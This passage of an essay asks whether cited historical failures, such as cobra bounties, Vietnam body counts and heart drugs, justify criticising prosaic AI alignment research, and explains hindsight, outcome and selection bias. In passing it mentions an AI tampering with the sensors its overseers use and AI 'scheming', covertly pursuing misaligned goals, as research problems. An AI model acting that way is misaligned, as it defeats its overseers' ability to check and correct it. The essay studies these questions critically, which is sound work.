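# Hindsight and survivorship bias in using streetlight failures as warnings for AI alignment research

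## What is the argument from streetlight failures?

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people in charge of them. Most now do prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with current machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. They train language models, test them for deception and examine their internal workings. A smaller group thinks that much of this effort goes to problems that are easy to study, while the problems that will decide whether advanced AI is safe get little attention. They call this "streetlighting", after an old joke. The complaint invites comparison with past cases, in medicine or in war, where people measured what was convenient and missed what mattered. Whether such comparisons are evidence depends on how people chose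 them.

### The joke and the terms

In the usual version, a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there, the drunk says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the earliest known printing to the Boston Herald of May 24, 1924, in which a man searches Copley Square for a $2 bill he dropped on Atlantic Avenue. O'Toole also found a 1932 version in Boys' Life without a drunk, and a 1945 version that has the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost. In a similar Persian tale of uncertain date, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard.

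In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to research, calling it "the principle of the drunkard's search". Noam Chomsky told it with a different moral, that scientists look where the light is because they have no other choice. The two readings differ because the drunk knows where he lost the keys, while researchers seldom know where to find what they are looking for.

The streetlight effect is searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The related McNamara fallacy is judging by what can be counted and treating what cannot be counted as unimportant. Daniel Yankelovich named it in a 1971 speech on marketing, after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War. Yankelovich described four steps: people measure what they can easily measure, disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that the rest does not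 matter much, and finally say that it does not exist. He thought the first step was fine as far as it goes. So a team that studies something easy, and remembers that it is only the easy part, may show the streetlight effect without committing the McNamara fallacy.

The easy thing is a proxy, a quantity or problem that researchers study in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure or solve. The one that matters is the target. In a cancer trial, tumor size may be the proxy and survival the target. A tractable-first program is a research effort that begins with a proxy or an easier version of its problem. A hard-part-first program starts with what its members consider the central difficulty.

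### The argument in premises

With these terms, the argument from streetlight failures has a short form.

1. Research programs that pursued convenient proxies failed to reach their targets.
2. Prosaic alignment pursues convenient proxies.
3. So prosaic alignment will probably fail to reach its target.

The argument can only conclude "probably", because nobody can deduce the fate of one research field from the fate of others. It is an argument from frequency, so it works only if most programs that pursued convenient proxies failed. The fact that some failed gives it almost no support. The argument depends on P(failure | convenient proxy), the chance that a program fails given that it pursued a convenient proxy. A list of failed programs that all pursued convenient proxies is evidence about P(convenient proxy | failure), which can be high even when the first probability is low.

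Even a high failure rate would not settle what alignment researchers should do instead. If 80% of tractable-first programs failed and 95% of hard-part-first programs did, the argument's conclusion would hold, but prosaic alignment would still be the better bet.

Some researchers agree that prosaic alignment pursues proxies without meaning it as an attack. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, argue that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Research therefore "must target alignment proxies", such as honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models built with a particular flaw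 so that researchers can study it. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the advanced AI itself. In research on making AI more capable, they say, the property of interest is usually easy to measure and each experiment quickly corrects the last.

If that is right, anyone who wants experimental evidence about alignment has to use proxies, and the second premise depends on the word "convenient". The critic has to show that researchers chose these proxies because they were easy, when they could have learned more about the target from other work. This claim about how researchers choose problems has a well-known defense.

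### Wentworth's two models

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favors theoretical approaches, published the defense, *The Field of AI Alignment*, on the forum LessWrong in December 2024. Wentworth (2024) opens with the joke, then says he had expected the field to settle on a productive shared approach. He thinks it has settled on easy problems "rather than problems which are plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". He takes this as given and says he isn't trying to persuade doubters. For the case against particular research agendas, he links to other posts, including one by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He then offers two models of why the field would end up this way.

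The first part of the argument is a model of selection among new researchers. Alice and Bob each get a few months of funding or training. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the people overseeing it cannot check. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. After those months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is not making progress on it, and moves to AI governance. Bob has "toy but tangible outputs" and a feeling of progress, so he stays, and funders keep supporting him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive. If the same thing happens with a few hundred newcomers, the field fills with people working on easier problems, even if no one in it ever decided to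 prefer them.

Wentworth adds a version for AI companies, in which a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI consults two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views can be stretched to permit the race, and the company adopts them.

The second model describes how an individual researcher turns to easier work. Carol also takes up eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which in extreme cases makes problems undetectable and so breaks the usual loop of trying, observing and fixing. She briefly wonders whether any solution could do without trustworthy sensors, but can't think of even a place to start, and "reflexively flinches away" to something easier. She may then justify the switch by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty and calling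 the problem impossible without it, by saying that the easier version makes useful marginal progress, or by hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether the easier work leads anywhere, because the people around her treat it as useful. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience see ways to start where Carol saw none, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

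Wentworth concedes that under the selection model, "it's totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus ...". He is right, but he understates the consequence. Bob would stay and Alice would leave whether or not debate is the better problem, so the model can't be used to distinguish a field that has gone wrong from one that has chosen well. That requires the object-level arguments the post links to. A reviewer who returned to the post a year later argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Another reviewer found the flinching model insightful but doubted that good alignment work has to begin from the whole problem, arguing that researchers with well-developed taste can also do it by following their curiosity.

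Wentworth argues from incentives and psychology. Apart from the joke and some remarks on how the alignment field recruited its members, the post has no history in it, and it names no earlier research program that chased a proxy and failed. An objection to the choice of historical cases therefore leaves his two models exactly where they were. (The best-known reply to him does use history. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, answered with a precedent from language modeling that points the other way.)

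### Who argues from historical failures

Other prominent advocates of the hard-part-first view also rely little on history. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), tsvibt warned newcomers that if they discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" they will be "stumbling around hopelessly under the streetlight", because minds are large, interdependent and full of features that nobody yet has the concepts to describe. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth. The discussion below the essay includes a hypothetical comparison in which the ancient Greeks try to reach the moon. Much current alignment research corresponds to drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and some interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, corresponds to grinding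 stones. Even in this comparison, the grinding eventually leads to telescopes and camera lenses, which help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and the field's most prominent pessimist, does use examples from real history, but they aren't about proxies. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Soares, a page titled *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares alignment to alchemy and to early submarines, which "often crashed, flooded, or exploded". Submarine builders learned from their wrecks, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity can't safely learn alignment that way. Yudkowsky makes the same case in *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, where he says the danger is having to succeed "on the first critical try". He allows that people might well solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. His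 reasoning depends on alignment being unlike earlier fields, whereas the argument from streetlight failures depends on a resemblance to them.

Bowkis and colleagues use history in a similar way. They cite the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves, as evidence that experts can misjudge research for decades. They add that physics recovered because experiments exposed the error, and that alignment may get no such safe correction. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, comes closer to arguing from a record of failures. He identifies five gaps in how alignment researchers handle evidence, including weak independent verification, and ties each to "well-documented failure modes in other high-reliability fields". But he uses these fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, mainly as models of good practice. He borrows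 aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours only as an analogy, because alignment "lacks the actuarial base-rate data" that would make such a number meaningful.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of AI safety researchers relying on one failed program as a warning. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, which it calls "a salutary tale of how science can go awry". The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and the gorilla Koko, by her trainer's account, learned more than a thousand. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had begun as a believer, recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers. His statistical analysis of the recordings showed that the trainers had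 been cueing Nim without knowing it. Funders withdrew after he published. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the scheming literature, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and hypotheses too vague to test.

The comparison with ape language research is an argument from precedent, but the ape research was not a streetlight failure. The researchers directly studied the question they cared about, whether an animal can learn language, but they measured too little. Counting exposed the mistake. If the case teaches anything about the McNamara fallacy, it is that a field can also go wrong by trusting impressions over numbers. The criticism of scheming research doesn't depend on this precedent either, since a missing control condition is a fault whether or not earlier researchers made similar mistakes.

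Few alignment writers hold the argument from streetlight failures in its numbered form, which is largely a reconstruction. It is more common as an impression. A reader who sees the word "streetlighting" and recalls the body counts of the Vietnam War, or the heart drugs that corrected a reading while patients died, can easily come away thinking that prosaic alignment's method has already been tested and found inadequate.

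### The objection

The objection is that the precedents may have been chosen because they failed. When a research program starts with a convenient proxy and misses its target, people retell it as a cautionary tale. When a program starts the same way and succeeds, people remember the discovery and forget the proxy. Anyone who collects examples of "research that studied what was easy" will therefore find mostly failures, whatever the true proportion. Ten remembered failures would be strong evidence against starting with a convenient proxy if only twelve programs had done so, but very weak evidence if five hundred had.

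Several errors can produce such a list. Selection on the outcome is choosing cases because of the result one is trying to explain or predict. Survivorship bias is drawing conclusions only from cases that passed some filter, such as being remembered. Here the cases that pass are failures, although the term suggests successes. Hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments, is judging a known outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was. It can make a proxy look like an obvious mistake when informed people at the time had good reason to use it. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the people making it knew.

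The remedy for hindsight and survivorship bias is to calculate a base rate from a reference class. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one, and a base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. For the argument from streetlight failures, the reference class would contain all kinds of research programs that started with tractable problems, including forgotten and successful ones, and the base rate would be the share that missed their targets.

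The same demand applies to precedents that favor prosaic alignment. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author is skeptical of attempts to solve alignment by mathematical proof because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often the product of "dumb hacks and intuitions", and expects alignment to go the same way. Deep learning is a somewhat better precedent than submarines or chimpanzees because it is more closely related to alignment, but it is only one field, and people cite it because it worked.

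## How do hindsight and selective citation distort a list of precedents?

A list of precedents can mislead because of which cases are on it and because readers know how each case ended. Knowing the outcome would be a problem even if the cases had been drawn at random. Psychologists have found that its effect on people's judgments is real but fairly modest. The choice of cases can distort readers' conclusions much more.

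### Knowing how it ended

In the classic experiment on hindsight bias, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted in 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students a 150-word account of the fighting that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked how likely each of four endings had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Four other groups were each also told that a different one of the endings had really happened, so three of these groups were told something false. Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21.3% among students given no ending and 38.4% among those told the Gurkhas had won.

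Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The six versions had 24 reported endings in total, and each ending seemed more likely to the people who thought it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while students who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. People can read histories of failed research the same way. If a program's proxy turned out to be useless, an early memo doubting it looks like a warning that everyone ignored, even though the same memo would look like ordinary grumbling if the program had succeeded.

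Trying to ignore a known outcome barely helps. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and the average difference only fell to 9.2 points. When he asked another 94 to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not known, the difference was 8.7 points. The same bias can affect the claim that "people at the time should have seen" that a proxy was bad, because that claim is a guess about what people knew before the outcome.

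Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At that rate, if informed people had given a proxy a 30% chance of failing, its failure would seem in hindsight to have had about a 46% chance. That is enough to make a reasonable bet look poor, but hardly enough to make it look like an obvious blunder. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an outcome thought it had been certain.

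The record of this experiment is mixed. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated the version in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists that success and two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. The general finding has much broader support. The review *Hindsight bias* (2012) reports that it had featured in more than 800 papers by 2012, on subjects including labor disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. Hindsight also affects how people see the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication, with 608 participants, of a 1977 study of this effect.

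Hindsight can also make people overconfident. The retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". A reader who thinks the bad proxies of the past were easy to spot will expect to spot the next one, and may then put too much trust in a proxy that passes inspection. Hindsight can therefore mislead defenders of prosaic alignment as much as its critics.

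### Judging the bet by the result

People also rate a decision lower when it turns out badly, even if they know exactly what the odds were. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose physician chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Twenty undergraduates rated the physician's decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Hindsight about the odds can't explain the gap, because the students were told the odds. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, even though all seven had shown the bias in their ratings.

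A patient's death might suggest that the physician missed something, so Baron and Hershey turned to gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher when the declined gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

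Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in the original. Most of them, however, thought outcomes should count. Only 44 said they should not, and they showed the bias too. So there is strong evidence that people judge decisions by their results, but weaker evidence that they do so against their own principles.

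Baron and Hershey point out that judging by results is sometimes right. Someone who has no idea what the decision-maker knew can reasonably suspect that a disaster followed from a bad decision. And if nobody knows how many red cards are in a deck, drawing a few is a good way to find out. The argument from streetlight failures uses past programs like cards drawn from such a deck, to estimate how often proxies fail. Outcome bias is an objection to saying that any one team chose badly because its proxy failed, but not to this kind of estimate. However, the estimate is only sound if the programs are chosen without regard to whether they failed.

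### Chosen examples persuade people who know they are chosen

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, tested whether people correct for a biased list by remembering that it is biased. They asked participants to bet on whether a founder who had graduated from college or one who had dropped out was more likely to have built a "unicorn", a startup worth more than $1 billion. Some participants first saw five unicorns with founders who had graduated, others saw five with founders who had dropped out, and a third group saw no examples. Many unicorns have one founder of each sort (Spotify's Martin Lorentzon graduated and Daniel Ek did not), so the first two groups could see the same five companies.

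The study gave participants several reasons to discount the examples they saw. They read that plenty of other examples pointed the other way. The researchers asked them questions about how the examples had been selected and excluded anyone who answered wrongly, which left 1,317 people. Participants also knew that the founders they were betting on would come from a representative database, and that a correct bet could win them a dollar.

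The graduate was the choice of 87% of people who had seen examples of graduates, 32% of those who had seen dropouts, and 47% of those who had seen no examples. Most participants were at least fairly confident. Many gave reasons, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative, although they had been given none.

A forced choice exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a small change of opinion can flip a bet, but the confidence ratings suggest that opinions still moved a good deal. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the two groups averaged −21 and 45. Lifchits and colleagues studied success stories in business and only speculate that chosen examples work this way elsewhere. Still, a typical list of streetlight failures tells a story about each case without warning readers how the cases were chosen, so they have less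 help than these participants had. Awareness of these biases is not rare among people who discuss alignment. LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth published his essay, has a page on *Hindsight bias* that retells the Gurkha experiment.

Lifchits and colleagues also describe how an author can mislead by choosing which feature of the cases to discuss, an error that gets less attention than ignoring failures or successes. Any large research program has dozens of features, such as who paid for it, how fast it had to deliver, whether its leaders were outsiders, and what it measured. An author can usually find a feature that a handful of failures share, or a handful of failures that share a chosen feature. In one of their illustrations, four of five highlighted successes have a certain feature, but only six of all 17 successes do, and the feature is associated with failure in the whole population.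 Similarly, a list of five failed programs that all used convenient proxies may reflect a search for programs with both properties, and the same five might also have had impatient sponsors in common.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists had this argument about their own methods more than thirty years ago. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined a popular explanation of why some developing countries grew so fast. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments kept unions weak and workers quiet, and concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow.

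Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labor repression, using US State Department reports on human rights, and compared the scores with growth per person between 1960 and 1982. She left out communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. Across the rest, repression had essentially no relationship with growth, and the trend line sloped slightly downward. Slow-growing countries repressed labor as often as fast-growing ones, but researchers trying to explain fast growth had not studied them.

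Her next comparison is closer to what happens with streetlight failures. Within East Asia alone, repression and growth did go together, and specialists in the region had done much to promote the theory. They had chosen their countries by region, but the average country in East Asia grew 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so the result was much the same as choosing by growth. A writer who takes precedents from books about misleading statistics is in the same position. Even if the writer didn't pick any case because it failed, the cases were included in those books because they had failed.

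Random sampling doesn't remove selection bias if the other cases are missing from the records. Geddes imagines a sixteenth-century military innovation. If stronger neighbors absorbed every state that failed to adopt it, all the states left in the eighteenth century will have it, and a random sample of them can't show whether it mattered. Similarly, a random sample of the research programs that historians have written about includes only programs that caught historians' attention.

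Geddes calls selected cases "ideal for digging into the details of how phenomena come about", and useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of. But they can't be used to test the theories they suggest. A later article, *Insights and Pitfalls*, adds that researchers should worry about selection even when they don't care whether their findings apply to other cases. In alignment, then, a well-documented failure can be worth studying closely even if it is a very poor guide to how often such failures happen. It can show how a proxy diverged from its target, and so what to check in a new proxy.

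### How cases become precedents

Some of the ways cases become well known favor failures, and others favor successes. Disasters attract official attention, but as Baron and Hershey remark, people do not usually set up "commissions of inquiry" into policies that turn out well. An inquiry produces testimony and a report, and sometimes a name for what went wrong. The name then shapes later searches. Anyone who looks for examples of the McNamara fallacy will find only failures, because nobody uses the term for cases where relying on a count worked.

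Once a proxy proves reliable, people call it a measurement and forget that anyone had to argue for it. Someone reading a mercury thermometer, for example, looks at the length of a column of mercury but says they are reading the temperature. Successful tractable-first programs are therefore hard to find, even for someone trying to count them, because people no longer describe them as using proxies.

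Dull failures often go unrecorded, while major successes get biographies. A research group might spend four years on a quantity that turns out to predict nothing, and when the grant ends, its members move on without writing it up. If most failures are like this, the famous cases could make a method look better than it is. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 programs fail and 20 of them become famous, while 300 succeed and 30 of them become famous. Failures would then make up 40% of the famous cases but 70% of all programs.

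Selective citation can over-represent either failures or successes, depending largely on whether people compile the list to warn others or to encourage bold tinkering. Lists of streetlight failures are meant as warnings, which is a good reason to think they over-represent failure, though it doesn't show by how much.

A collection of examples can also become biased without anyone intending it. Philosophers of science, who have also disputed Larry Laudan's list of successful theories that turned out false, rely on a small stock of historical cases. Bolinska and Martin argue in *The Tragedy of the Canon* that this stock was assembled haphazardly. Cases that entered a debate early tend to stay in it, and writers choose cases they already know, famous scientists, or episodes they happen to like. Each choice may be sensible, but the resulting collection overrepresents physics and revolutions and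 underrepresents the ordinary work that makes up most of science.

For generations, philosophers used a story about light to show that a theory deserves special credit for predicting something new. In 1817 the French Academy of Sciences announced a prize for work on diffraction, the way light bends around obstacles. Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a paper that treated light as a wave. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who thought light was made of particles, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the center of a small disk's shadow, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

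In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall checked the sources and found a less dramatic story. Fresnel had only one competitor, and a weak one. The prize citation avoided the question of what light is, and the judges who believed light was made of particles kept that belief for some time. The committee was most impressed by how well Fresnel's theory explained diffraction around a straight edge, an effect that was already well known. Bolinska and Martin think the story lasted mainly because it was old. John Stuart Mill and William Whewell were already arguing over wave optics in the mid-1800s.

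They also describe how philosophers' use of such cases changed. Writers first chose them to illustrate a point, for which a simplified story is fine. Later writers treated the same stories as evidence for the point, although nobody had picked or checked them for that purpose. The Vietnam body counts can be misused in the same way. They illustrate the McNamara fallacy well, but that doesn't make them evidence of how often programs built on measurement fail.

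### How much a filtered list can show

A short calculation shows how strong the filter's effect can be. Let f be the share of tractable-first programs that really fail. Let a be the chance that people cite a program if it failed, and b the chance that they cite it if it succeeded. Cited failures then make up f·a of all programs, and cited successes make up (1 − f)·b. The share of failures among cited cases is

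f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b).

Suppose that people cite 20% of failures and 1% of successes, and that only 30% of tractable-first research programs fail. Out of 1,000 programs, 300 fail and people cite 60 of them. The other 700 succeed and people cite seven. Failures are then 60 of the 67 cited cases, or about 90%. If 70% of programs fail instead, the list has 140 failures and three successes, so failures make up about 98% of it. Tractable-first research usually succeeds in the first case and usually fails in the second, but a reader who saw ten cited examples from each could easily miss the difference.

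This weakens a run of failures as evidence of a high failure rate. The chance that five programs drawn at random all failed is 0.7⁵ if the true failure rate is 70% and 0.3⁵ if it is 30%, so the draw favors the 70% rate by about 69 to 1. For five cases that came through the filter, the chances are about 0.979⁵ and 0.896⁵, and the ratio is about 1.6 to 1. A reader who initially considered the two rates equally likely would be 99% sure of the higher one after the random draw, but 61% sure after reading the filtered list.

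The result depends only on the ratio of a to b, meaning how many times likelier people are to cite a failure than a success:

| Citation ratio (a ÷ b) | Failures among cited cases if 30% really fail | Failures among cited cases if 70% really fail | How far five cited failures favor the 70% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 69 to 1 |
| 2 | 46% | 82% | 18 to 1 |
| 5 | 68% | 92% | 4.5 to 1 |
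| 20 | 90% | 98% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 98% | over 99% | 1.1 to 1 |

If failures are twice as likely to be cited as successes, five cited failures are still decent evidence of a high failure rate. If they are 20 times as likely, it would take about 48 cited failures to match five randomly sampled ones, so adding a few more to the list achieves very little. At that same ratio, a single cited success favors the 30% failure rate by about 5 to 1, enough to cancel about 18 cited failures. Because people rarely cite successes, one on the list suggests that many more went uncited.

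Nobody has measured a or b for research programs, and the figures of 0.20 and 0.01 are illustrative. The calculation also treats all failures as equally likely to be cited, when spectacular ones are clearly more likely to be. Anyone who knew the ratio of a to b could correct for selective citation by dividing the list's ratio of failures to successes by it. If a list had nine failures for every success and the ratio of a to b were 20, the true failure rate would be about 31%. Statisticians make such corrections when they deliberately over-sample a rare outcome, as Lifchits and colleagues note, but they know how they drew their samples. The total number of programs would also help, but a list of precedents includes neither that number nor the ratio of a to b. Sixty cited failures out of 1,000 programs would suggest a lower failure rate than 140 would, as long as people cite failures equally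 often in both cases.

The calculation doesn't show that tractable-first programs usually succeed. If someone has other grounds for thinking that 70% of them fail, a heavily filtered list should barely change that estimate in either direction. Swapping a and b makes a method look more successful than it is. If people were 20 times likelier to cite successes, a method that failed 70% of the time would show failures in only about 10% of cited cases, and a list of its successes would be equally weak evidence.

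### The missing comparison

Even a complete count of tractable-first programs would leave out the comparison with hard-part-first ones, and a method that usually fails can still be the better bet. Suppose that someone could follow 100 programs of each type:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable-first | 30 | 70 |
| Hard-part-first | 10 | 90 |

A critic could compile a long, accurate list of the tractable-first programs that failed. A funder who read only that list and switched to hard-part-first research would give up two-thirds of the successes, assuming the programs cost the same and aim at equally valuable targets.

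Geddes shows how filling in all four cells can weaken a historical claim. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that pressure from foreign powers, especially defeat in war, contributed to nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries with the kind of villages and landowners that Skocpol's theory requires. She found eight cases in which one of these countries lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. A revolution followed within 20 years only once, in Bolivia in 1952. Two other revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without a recent defeat. Geddes grants that a looser definition of foreign pressure might make Mexico and Nicaragua fit the theory, but notes that it would also add dozens of cases in which a country came under pressure and had no revolution.

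A list of failures can also mislead when one approach is much more common than the other. Suppose 900 programs are tractable-first and 100 are hard-part-first, with the same success rates as in the table. Then 630 tractable-first programs and 90 hard-part-first programs fail. Seven-eighths of the failures started with a convenient proxy, but so did nine-tenths of all programs. Convenient proxies are slightly rarer among the failures because programs that start with them succeed more often. Lifchits and colleagues state the general rule that if a feature is more common among successes than in the whole population, having it goes with a better chance of success. The same reasoning applies to failures. A list of only failures could therefore support the critics if it were representative and someone knew how common convenient proxies were among all programs, but lists of streetlight failures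 meet neither condition.

Defenders of hard-part-first research can fairly reply that people who start with the hard part may also choose harder targets, so the table's two rows may not be comparable. For example, 80 of the 100 tractable-first programs might have had fairly easy targets, with 30 successes, while the other 20 had hard targets and all failed. Of the 100 hard-part-first programs, ten might have had easy targets, with five successes, and 90 hard targets, also with five successes. The totals would still be 30 and 10, but hard-part-first programs would have the higher success rate on both easy targets (50% against 38%) and hard ones (6% against 0%). Both camps agree that aligning very advanced AI would be a hard target, so any count of past programs has to record how hard each one's target was, preferably as people judged it before they knew the result.

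## What do the most-cited failures show on closer inspection?

Famous failures are worth studying closely only if the stories about them are accurate. Four stories come up repeatedly in warnings about measurement:

| Case | Proxy | Target | Why people chose the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake bounties in British India | Dead snakes handed in | Fewer deaths from snakebite | Officials could count and pay for each snake |
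| The Vietnam War | Enemy soldiers killed | An enemy too weak to keep fighting | The war had no front line to follow |
| Heart drugs in the 1980s | Irregular heartbeats | Survival after a heart attack | Irregular beats predicted death, and small trials could measure them |
| Alzheimer's research | Amyloid protein in the brain | Slower mental decline | Genetic evidence suggested that amyloid starts the disease |

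### The cobra bounty

In the usual story, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, and the city had more cobras than before. The economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in a 2001 book. Bibek Debroy, in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), wrote that there is little historical evidence for the story, and The Juggernaut's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* reached the same conclusion.

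*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian conservation group Friends of Snakes Society, reports a more detailed search of newspapers and government records. The bounties were real. In 1872 the Madras government began paying two annas for each venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March. In May 1873, after paying out £15,728 in a year, the government halved the rate and limited it to cobras. A newspaper then mentioned an allegation that some people were breeding cobras for the reward, but added that the region had so much scrubland that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

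In 1877 the Bombay government argued against raising its rewards for killing snakes, saying there could be "little doubt" that this would encourage people to breed them, but it cited no example. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary called breeding "highly improbable" and thought the rumor came from people who picked up snake eggs and kept them until they hatched. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who supported bounties, wrote in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes would never pay, because the snakes take too long to grow. The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution for one.

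The society wants people to stop using the term, and missing records don't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra, but a case without a documented failure doesn't belong on a list of failures. Hanoi's rat bounty of 1902 would be a better example. According to an article from the Foundation for Economic Education, French officials paid for rat tails, then noticed live rats without tails and later found rat farms in the suburbs. But the bounty failed because people gamed a payment, and a research proxy can fail when nobody is gaming it, as happened with the heart drugs.

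### Body counts in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam couldn't measure progress by the capture of cities, and Washington never let them launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos. They hoped instead to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. The historian Edwin Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, ranks the body count among their most important statistics. Critics say the body count misled the people running the war and helped lose it. The evidence that it misled them is much stronger, although it did so in a less obvious way than the popular story suggests.

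Many reports from the field were false. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam, recalled superiors telling him over the radio to make up a body count. According to War Room, the Army War College's online journal, the retired brigadier general Douglas Kinnard later sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. About 67% replied, according to the bookseller World of Books. The historian Lewis Sorley, quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, puts the share who called the body count "often inflated" at 61%. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general's comment that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief."

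Kinnard's generals were looking back, so hindsight may have influenced their answers. But junior officers had made the same complaint in a 1970 Army study of professionalism, while the war was still going on. They described quotas, and orders to go out and recount until they had enough bodies.

The totals may nevertheless have been about right. Moïse argues that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where Americans could count them. Bombs and artillery killed some in places that nobody inspected afterward, disease killed others, and units often carried away their dead. He thinks these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, which draws mainly on the historian Gregory Daddis, estimates that headquarters' figures were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent. The two explanations are hard to reconcile,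 since Askonas credits the accuracy partly to careful assessments of bombing and artillery strikes, which Moïse says were seldom practical. But both reject the idea that headquarters went wrong by greatly overestimating enemy deaths.

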